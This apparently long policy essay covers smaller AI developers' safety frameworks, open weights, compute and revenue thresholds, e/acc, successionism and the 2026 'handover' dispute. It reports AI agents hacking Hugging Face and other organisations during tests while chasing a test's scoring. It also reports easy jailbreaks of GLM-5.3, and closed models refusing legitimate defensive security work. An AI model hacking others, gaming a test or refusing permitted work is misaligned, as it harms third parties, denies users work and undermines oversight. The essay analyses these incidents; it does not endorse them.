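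Z.ai has disclosed more than the other two about how it operates. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has an unpublished strategy for existential risk and formal rules for using its models internally. The rules cover hacking, scheming and automated AI research, though they are less strict than its rules for public releases. It also said it keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal behaviour. These answers suggest that Z.ai takes some precautions that its public documents don't show, but outsiders cannot verify them.

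DeepSeek is harder to judge because it says so little. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese government had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so its silence may partly reflect state orders.

The Chinese government does not seem to be pressing these companies to publish more about catastrophic risk. Z.ai and DeepSeek have signed safety commitments drawn up by a state research institute, which include assessing how people might abuse their systems, but neither has published a framework of its own. DeepSeek also helped write a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI, which does not mention frontier risks. Two days after the open model Kimi K3 launched, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source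 LLM* (2026) promoted it as close to the world's leading closed models.

### Why startups publish their weights

Publishing weights helps a startup compete with richer companies. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) describes it as part of Mistral's plan to compete with DeepSeek and better-funded developers. A free model attracts users whom a startup could not afford to reach by advertising, and some of them later pay for hosting or support. Moonshot has gained users in the US this way. Fortune reports that the American startup Cursor used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for simpler work.

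Thinking Machines, an American startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its own model, Inkling. Skipping a precaution at Moonshot could therefore affect other companies' models. If Kimi K2.5 had unwanted behaviors, Inkling might learn some of them unless Thinking Machines noticed and corrected them.

Mistral also argues from principle that organisations should control the AI they depend on. The US government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off Anthropic's customers for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access" in this way. This matters to a hospital or bank that has built its systems around a model. Publishing the weights also spreads power, since no single company or government can decide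 who may use the technology, and it lets researchers examine a model in ways a closed developer might not allow.

Open models can help defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai because Anthropic's refused much of the work. Mistral makes the same point, citing a test in which a model has to reproduce a software flaw and then repair it. Mistral says its Large 4 model scored 82%, while some leading closed models scored close to zero because they refused.

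Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model, whether the user is a defender or a criminal. Anthropic's programme for Mythos shows that a developer can lift restrictions for approved defenders without giving the model to everyone. But approval takes time, which Hugging Face did not have in the middle of an attack, and a foreign government can still shut the programme down. The case for open weights is therefore strong for models whose misuse society could survive, and much weaker for a model that could help start a pandemic.

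### Smaller companies with safety frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks. Most are giants such as Microsoft and Amazon, but the list also includes two Western startups: Magic, which develops coding models in San Francisco, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Naver, South Korea's largest search company, are smaller than the American giants but still have substantial resources.

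METR looked for nine elements in each document. All twelve companies describe how they will restrict misuse, who is accountable and how they will update the rules. The four smaller ones differ on the other six elements:

| Element | Magic | Cohere | G42 | Naver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Protection of the weights from theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
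| Conditions for halting a release | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | No | No | Yes | No |
| A timetable for tests | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

G42's framework contains all nine elements, as do Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Cohere's framework focuses on harms that matter to its business customers, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and sets no threshold for catastrophic capabilities.

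Magic is the most useful comparison with Mistral because it had only about two dozen staff when it published its safety policy in 2024. Even so, the policy covers hacking, biological weapons, automated AI research and models that copy themselves without permission. Magic promised to develop detailed tests for all four before deploying a frontier coding model. On paper, that makes it one of the most careful startups.

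METR compared what the documents promise, which doesn't show that the four companies kept to them. Magic's promise also requires little of the company until it has a frontier model to deploy. Much larger developers weakened their pledges to pause as their models became more powerful, so an early promise from a company far from the frontier is weak evidence of how it would behave at the frontier. Signing a shared commitment is even weaker evidence. Twenty companies, including Mistral, have agreed to publish frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but Mistral had still not published one by June 2026.

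### How the law treats small developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish basic information when they release such a model and report serious safety incidents. But only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York has amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to use the same thresholds.

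The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, unless they pose systemic risk (Digital Watch Observatory, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

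Mistral has not disclosed how much computation Large 4 took, but if each of its 3,800 processors performed 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would perform about 3.3 × 10^23 a day. At that rate they would pass the European threshold in a month and the American one in ten months. Large 4 is therefore probably covered in Europe but not in California or New York. Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai probably earned less than $500 million in 2025, so California would not have required them to publish a framework this year even if they had trained a much larger model.

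Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot see. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that companies must give their frameworks and reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. The Code requires them to manage four risks: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mistral has therefore agreed to manage dangers that its chief executive doubts, though outsiders can't easily check how well it does so.

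The main reason for exempting small companies is that the cost of complying does not shrink with the company. When Mistral hired its 100th employee in September 2024, a ten-person compliance team would have been a tenth of its staff, but only 0.2% of the staff at a company of 5,000. Heavy rules could therefore protect the largest developers from competition, as Mensch fears. In its proposals for European AI policy, Mistral asks for a fast track for compliance. Another reason for exemptions based on computing power is that a model trained with little computation is less likely to be the first with a dangerous ability.

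If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would then miss models just as capable as those it was meant to catch. It may already miss some strong models. Kimi K3 probably uses about 50 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training it would pass 10^26 operations only with more than 330 trillion tokens of data, many times what developers are known to have used.

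The revenue threshold is harder to defend. A company that gives away its weights earns nothing from the downloads, so it could release a dangerous model to anyone and still fall below the threshold. The exemption also favours companies too poor to pay damages for the harm they cause, whereas Texas made its drillers buy insurance. And if two dozen people at Magic could write a framework, writing one can't be very burdensome, although serious testing would cost much more.

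### Money, country, belief or staff

Number of staff is the weakest explanation for the differences. Alibaba is enormous, but by June 2026 its AI business had published only four papers on large-scale risks and no framework. xAI had published no such papers. Magic had a tiny fraction of the employees of Alibaba or Mistral but did better than either, at least on paper.

Money explains why startups publish weights better than it explains why they don't test or disclose. A company with billions in the bank can afford to run a public hacking test and write a paragraph about what the result means for safety. Human uplift trials are harder to afford because they require volunteers, experts and secure facilities, and even the richest developers had skipped them for their flagship models.

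A company's home country seems to matter more to whether it publishes a safety framework. All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published one by June 2026, while Mistral and the three Chinese companies had not. California's SB 53 cannot be the whole reason, because all five American companies had published theirs before it took effect. Some companies outside the United States have also published frameworks, including Cohere, G42 and Naver. The Chinese government has little interest in public disclosure, which probably explains much of why the Chinese companies had not published frameworks, but it cannot explain why Mistral, a French company, had not.

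Mistral's leaders think the warnings about dangerous AI are exaggerated, and the company has acted on that view. In mid-2026, when it was three years old, it still had no public safety framework. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, published its first framework in September 2023, when it was two. The comparison isn't perfect because Anthropic had more money at that age, but Magic published a framework with much less.

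Believing in the danger does not guarantee caution, however. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, yet Z.ai later published GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards. Disbelief in the danger best explains Mistral's conduct, while commercial pressure and weak demands from the state together best explain Z.ai's. More funding would probably do little to change either company. A legal duty to test models and publish the results would at least apply to developers whether or not they believe in the danger.

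## Founders who reject caution on principle

Mistral's chief executive thinks the warnings about dangerous AI are exaggerated. Other founders and investors oppose caution for reasons that would still hold if the danger were proven. Some believe restraint would delay cures, stifle the economy or give governments too much power, and that this would do more harm than AI. A few believe it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity.

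Many people mix these views, but each calls for a different reply. Evidence that a model could help start a pandemic should persuade someone who only doubts the danger. Someone who fears restraint might accept the same evidence and still object to a global body that polices computer chips. The threat of human extinction matters little to anyone who thinks it would be better for AI to replace humanity.

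These founders also differ in how much they are at fault. Founders who sincerely doubt the danger may be blameless, but those who accept a known risk because they think restraint is worse are reckless unless they have good reasons for thinking so. Founders who would accept the end of humanity are also reckless, but they are malicious only if they want it to happen, as members of a few apocalyptic movements do.

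### The physics of effective accelerationism

The physicist Guillaume Verdon launched effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, under the name Beff Jezos. He called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Verdon had led work on quantum machine learning at Google X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects. According to the investor Joe Lonsdale in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Verdon started the movement to oppose people who wanted less economic growth or expected technology to end in disaster.

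Two months after the launch, Verdon and another pseudonymous author, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter driven by an outside source of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and spread more of it. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as later stages of the same process, and they want people to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. As a list of premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

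1. The laws of physics favour matter that captures more energy and spreads it more widely.
2. Intelligent life and free markets do this better than whatever came before them.
3. The universe therefore tends towards larger and more intelligent civilisations.
4. People should help bring about what the universe tends towards.
5. The best way to help is to develop AI as fast as possible, without central restraint.

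The physics comes from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares a process with the same process run backwards. If a system gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T, then

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

where each probability assumes that the system begins at the start of that path, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A process that gives off heat equal to 10kT is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This is why ash does not turn back into a log. But the theorem does not show that the log will burn, because it compares burning only with burning in reverse, and the log might instead lie on the forest floor for years. England's theory goes further, but it concerns how lifelike structures might arise, which is a long way from a forecast about civilisations. Even a sympathetic essay, Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism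 (e/acc) is good*, suggests that explaining life and consciousness may require very different physics from today's.

Capturing energy also does not require intelligence. A wildfire releases a forest's energy much faster than the forest's animals do, and bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without brains. Human economies have used more energy as they have grown, which fits the theory, but the history of one species is not enough to establish a law.

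Even if the universe did favour intelligent civilisations, it would not follow that anyone ought to help, since a fact about what tends to happen does not settle what should happen. Smallpox spread for centuries because it was well adapted to its hosts, and people were right to eradicate it. An accelerationist can reply that the movement endorses only the growth of life and intelligence, because those are good, and not everything nature does. But that reply rests on a judgment about what is good, not on thermodynamics. Verdon may not mind, since he has called e/acc a "meta-religion" that involves having faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence.

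Saying that progress is the will of the universe is also in tension with campaigning against the people who obstruct it. Regulators are a threat to progress only if they can stop it, and in that case the outcome depends on human choices and people can ask which outcome they want.

Even for someone who values growth above everything else, the case for developing AI as fast as possible is weak, because an extinct civilisation doesn't grow. Verdon and bayeslord answer that free markets will find the best uses of a new technology, and that this is better than fear-mongering. Markets do often outperform planners, partly because bad companies fail and others learn from them, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone.

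### The case that restraint kills

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that free markets and technology reinforce each other and lift people out of poverty, while centralised systems neglect the individual. He treats existential risk and the precautionary principle as parts of a long campaign to demoralise society. He also claims that slowing AI "will cost lives" and that preventable deaths caused in this way are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

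Andreessen is right that delay could kill people, but a delay could still save lives on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction enough. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Even if AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent only one death in ten, a cut of more than 0.075 points would be enough. These thresholds ignore future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for care.

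The same arithmetic also counts against waiting indefinitely. If AI could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile, and further years of testing may reduce the risk by less and less. Andreessen avoids the calculation because he thinks the chance of extinction is close to zero. In a separate 2023 essay, he dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as a "category error". Someone who doesn't share his doubts about the danger therefore has no reason to accept his charge of murder.

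The fear of tyranny is harder to answer. To stop anyone from training a dangerous model, governments might need to monitor every large data centre, and a government with that power could use it against its critics. A global tyranny equipped with AI might also be impossible to overthrow, so both sides are worried about something irreversible. But this objection applies only to some forms of restraint. Governments gain no new power when a developer tests its own model before publishing the weights, or when a law requires the developer to buy insurance.

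Vitalik Buterin, a friendly opponent of Verdon who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for "defensive". He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and to avoid concentrating power. His approach keeps much of what accelerationists value, but it works only if defences are ready before the attacks.

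### Successionism

Andreessen's manifesto imagines a world of 50 billion people, so he does not want AI to replace humanity. Successionists would allow that, and their idea is older than today's AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in the 1980s that humanity's genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" and that people should welcome a world run by "the children of our minds", according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*.

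Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the best-known scientist now defending the view. He says that AI may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that AI, or people enhanced by it, will take over: no single authority can decide for all of humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most resources and power.

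These reasons support the prediction that succession will happen, which is debatable. Countries have restrained some technologies without a world government, for instance by largely ending nuclear weapons tests. Even if succession were certain, its timing and what the successors were like would still matter, so there would still be reason to be careful.

Larry Page's views on this are known mostly from other people's accounts. In 2015 the Google co-founder reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to digital minds taking over. Opponents of factory farming popularised that word, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Page's charge has some force, because a conscious AI's suffering would matter even though the AI was not human. But treating two kinds of being as equals gives neither a right to replace the other, and people who oppose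 cruelty to animals do not usually think that animals should replace humanity.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks what kind of AI would deserve to take over. He organised a symposium on the "Worthy Successor" in New York in September 2025, which Sigal Samuel attended and describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella sees no reason to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes". He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggests that if AI could carry the flame further and experience bliss that people cannot imagine, perhaps people should let it.

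Faggella's torch comparison includes no way to check whether an AI is conscious, and no accepted test exists. A universe full of brilliant machines that felt nothing would be a disaster by his own standard. Verdon and bayeslord say in their notes that unconscious forms of higher intelligence would lose out to conscious ones in evolution. They offer little evidence for this, and chess programs beat every human player without showing any sign of consciousness.

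A successionist who took this uncertainty seriously would be in no hurry. If the successors might flourish for a billion years, waiting a thousand years to get them right would use up a millionth of that time, and would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about one in a million. The best counterargument is that civilisation might collapse during the wait. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, a ten-year wait would remove about 1% of the chance of success. It would still be worthwhile if it made success more than about one percentage point likelier, which is an easy threshold to meet while nobody can test an AI for consciousness. Faggella's followers therefore have a reason to be more careful than Verdon's, at least if they mean the word "worthy".

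Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Successionists can answer that AI minds would be valuable to themselves as well, perhaps more intensely. This makes the machines' interests harder to dismiss, but it doesn't cancel the interests of the people who would be removed. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, objects that people never agreed to what Page and Sutton would do to them. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he accuses the two of "playing dice with humanity's future". He would make it a crime to try to build AI that could overpower humanity and was designed to have self-interest.

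Successionists have a stronger argument when they point out that humanity will change anyway. Samuel agrees, and thinks a humanism that treats present-day people as the final version is inadequate. But people who slowly change themselves or their children can stop if they dislike the results, which they couldn't do if they were suddenly replaced.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why successionism might appeal to people who build AI. Working on a technology that may kill everyone is uncomfortable, so they are drawn to stories in which they are heroes and the future turns out well. Successionism is one such story, though it is less common than the belief that it is better for the good side to build AI first. This explanation is a reason to examine successionism more closely, but it doesn't prove that successionism is false.

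### What they control

Accelerationists have plenty of money. Andreessen Horowitz manages tens of billions of dollars and led a large funding round for Mistral in 2023. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. He and the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan both invested in Verdon's company, Extropic.

Extropic is a hardware firm that wants to build the world's most efficient computers. Its chips could affect who can train a dangerous model, even if the company never trains one itself. Training costs are falling threefold a year. At that rate, chips that made training ten times cheaper would let an actor with $1 million afford a capability that now costs $500 million in 3.6 years instead of 5.7, and would shorten everyone else's wait by the same two years. Extropic is still a small company with an unproven technology, so this is only a future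 possibility.

Successionists seem to have fewer resources but better access to AI labs. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, as did people from think tanks that advise the US government. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if humans did not survive, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the author David Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics".

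These anecdotes don't show how common the view is. People who attend a symposium don't necessarily agree with it, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that she has also heard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better took its place, but she doubts that many believe it.

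### Whether the movement faded

By 2026, some observers thought e/acc had nearly died out. Its followers had largely stopped posting. AI had become an ordinary business tool that many people associated with lost jobs, and it was hard to feel rebellious for liking such a widely used technology.

But the accelerationist movement may also have gone quiet because it was getting what it wanted. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Samuel argues that wealthy accelerationists removed obstacles to their vision by befriending the administration. However, many companies with no interest in the movement's ideas about thermodynamics wanted the same policies,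 so it is hard to tell how much the movement contributed.

Accelerationists have not won outright either. California's safety law is in force, and in June 2026 Trump's own Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, which opponents of central restraint cannot count as a success. Verdon signed the November 2026 statement that Anthropic was not a safe company. He may have become more worried about AI, but accelerationists have also long quarreled with Anthropic over regulation, and the statement gave them a chance to continue that dispute.

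### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people want humanity to survive but want AI to run the world. Teslo calls this "handoverism" and distinguishes it from successionism. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would prefer to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned with their values. Anyone who insists on that condition could be very cautious about building AI. But nobody knows how to meet it, and an AI that ran the world might be impossible to remove.

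In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (November 25, 2026), Mills reported, citing anonymous sources, a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also described an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that summed up a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

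The report also drew on past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of safety-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Supporters of the idea compare it to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are safer. Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

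Amodei replied in a post the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he compared letting AI govern to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made faster decisions. He opposed letting AI govern but distinguished this from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. Even with such tasks, he thought it might be right to slow down or stop when AI was building its own successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

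Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). He said they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. The rivals had a commercial motive to criticise Anthropic, whose shares had started trading six days earlier. Meta's Alexandr Wang had said nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

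The critics disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports handing control to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's essays and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Both could be right if Amodei sincerely opposes rule by AI but is building something likely to lead to it. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, similarly argues that a company cannot claim to respect democracy while racing to replace people with machines that nobody voted for.

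The denial concerns Amodei's own opinion, but the original report was mainly about his staff. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight, but that doesn't tell us what employees expect to happen later. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handover, with a higher share inside AI companies, though this is one writer's impression rather than a survey result.

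Many of these people may expect handover without wanting it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus" and argued against it in a Harvard lecture in October, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He said people share it because they think handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball argues that believers in the consensus would have predicted far more unemployment by now, given what AI can already do. This is some evidence that people lose control more slowly than expected, though Ball admits he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete human ones.

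Mowshowitz's criticism applies to the whole industry. He argues that most AI leaders know handover is a bad solution but have no better one, short of not building superintelligence. A developer who fails to plan could therefore reach the same result as one committed to handover.

### Whether ideology predicts conduct

No founder who openly campaigns for e/acc seems to have built a frontier model. Verdon makes chips, Andreessen invests, and Tan funds startups. There is therefore no direct evidence of how safely such a founder would run a frontier lab.

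Musk comes closest to being an example of ideology producing carelessness. He initially opposed Page's successionism, but Teslo reports that he now describes the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for "a biological bootloader", meaning humanity (a bootloader is the small program that starts a larger one). His company xAI trains frontier models and received an F from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. But Musk has also warned about AI for more than a decade and publicly supported calls for greater caution in 2026, so his beliefs could just as easily have suggested that his company would be careful.

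Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, and Google DeepMind came third of nine in the same rating. If Page holds the views that others attribute to him, the laboratory is still not among the least careful, perhaps because he no longer manages it. Altman once told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", but his company, OpenAI, came second.

Developers who believe AI is dangerous can still put others at risk. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes "doomer accelerationism", whose adherents fear AI and build it anyway. At best they hope that building it will teach them how to control it, and at worst they cannot think of anything else to do. Such a developer might test its models thoroughly and still be the first to build one that nobody can stop.

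Ideology probably matters more where one person can act alone. A chief executive has to satisfy investors, customers, staff and regulators, which limits how far the executive can act on personal beliefs. A researcher who thinks it is wrong to keep AI under human control could act on that belief with only a copy of the weights, or by weakening a safeguard that nobody else checks. No laboratory has publicly reported such a case, but the researcher Samuel met over drinks already works at one.

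## Large firms whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk

Meta and xAI can afford to train frontier models, and Nvidia designs the chips that most developers use. Mistral's chief executive also doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe, but his company has far fewer chips, so a leader with Meta's budget could do far more harm by wrongly dismissing the danger.

### LeCun's technical argument

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI.

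While at Meta, LeCun argued that language models could not reason at length. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance, e, of leading the answer astray. If errors are independent and the model cannot recover from them, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n

If each token had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. LeCun also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. In his view, humans want to dominate because they evolved in competitive social groups, and a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in.

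His new company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models" meant to understand physics and remember what has happened (Smith (2025)). In a lecture at Brown University (2026), he said that it "might be dangerous" for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences. This is an argument for a different kind of AI, but also a reason to be careful with current AI, which companies already use as agents.

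LeCun made his fullest recent case against catastrophic AI risk in Seoul in October 2026, as reported in the Korean news article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026). He said that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers, and that no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take over, because progress comes gradually and in many fields. He argued that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet.

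Recent test results have weakened LeCun's calculation about errors. In a simulated 32-step network attack that British and American government testers ran in July, a model that got each step right 90% of the time and could not recover from mistakes would finish about 3% of its attempts. The two best models finished six and seven out of ten. They must either have got at least 98% of steps right or have noticed and corrected their errors, which LeCun's formula assumes they cannot do.

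LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is also a large one. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, guided by an employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many considered the hardest open problem in mathematics. Software skills matter more for safety, because a model needs them to break into computers and to help build its successors. LeCun may still be right that language models understand the physical world poorly, but a model could do a great deal of damage through computers alone.

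His claim that developers can train models to refuse is true of some models but not others. Simple tricks got past the refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and users can remove the refusals from any open-weight model. The comparison with jets has a similar weakness. Jets are safe largely because regulators certify them and investigators study every crash, and few countries have anything like this for AI.

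LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test agents. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in supports him on the sandboxes. But he also said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. The attack didn't require a drive to dominate, since the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored. Even if these accidents were preventable, some of the richest and most experienced laboratories failed to prevent them.

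### Huang and the charge of self-interest

Huang told Axios (2026) in July that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and that scaring workers and companies away from using AI was the greater danger. At a meeting in September he urged governments to regulate practical harms instead of theoretical ones, and compared AI to cars, which became safer as they improved. He also worries that frightened young people will not bother going to college.

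The podcaster Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied that the figure had no basis in science and that the record of AI "doomers" was "literally horrible" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). A month earlier, Hinton had called such estimates a "wild guess".

Huang is right that nobody can calculate this probability, but his own figure is no better founded. He told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the old probability by a measure of how well the evidence fits, so a person who really assigned a 0% chance would stay at 0% whatever the evidence. Huang was probably speaking loosely. But showing that 10% is a guess isn't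 enough, because even a one in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. His argument needs evidence that the risk is tiny, and he has offered little.

The forecasters' record is also better than he suggests. Nobody can yet check predictions about 2030, but researchers had long warned that agents might leave their test environments and pursue goals in unintended ways. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted that their agents had hacked other organisations during tests.

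Some respected academics share his impatience. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He thinks many of the young people who talk about it at AI companies have never built real products, and that such talk does harm when it dominates public debate. His point may explain why the fear spread, but it does not address the reasons Hinton and Bengio give for sharing that fear, and both of them have built a great deal.

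Huang also accuses companies that issue warnings of self-interest. In July he suggested that some of them wanted regulations "to their advantage". In September he told investors that the cybersecurity industry was about to launch products, and suggested that there was no better way to create demand than to create a problem (Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026)). LeCun, by contrast, calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Warnings that hurt the industry could still help one company's lobbyists, but LeCun and Huang are unlikely to both be right about whether they help sales.

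The charge that regulation is meant to shut out startups is plausible, but California exempts developers with smaller revenues from having to write a safety framework. Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia sells more chips if governments leave AI alone, but Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, thinks he is a sincere optimist. Motives on either side are a reason to check the arguments, but they do not show which side is right.

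Huang dismisses the risk of extinction, but not safety in general. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) reports that in March he praised the desire to warn people about AI's abilities but objected to scaring them. Hong quotes him as calling safety "paramount" and saying that the industry should go as fast as it can, "but not faster than we should".

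### Meta

Meta's leaders have changed their tone more than once. LeCun was the company's public voice on science for years, though he did not run its products. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory, and LeCun left a few months later.

In July 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that the question was who would have access to superintelligence, not whether it would exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In August he followed with a 6,500-word essay naming concentrated power as the main risk. He found it "surprising" that AI developers' talk was so "filled with doom", and could not understand why people who believed it would hurry to build the technology.

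Wang sounded quite different in November, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). He found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI that improved itself without limits, or one a thousand times smarter than they were. He also criticised the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable, a view close to what his employer had written in July. According to Wang, Zuckerberg wants every laboratory to use most of its computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improving AI.

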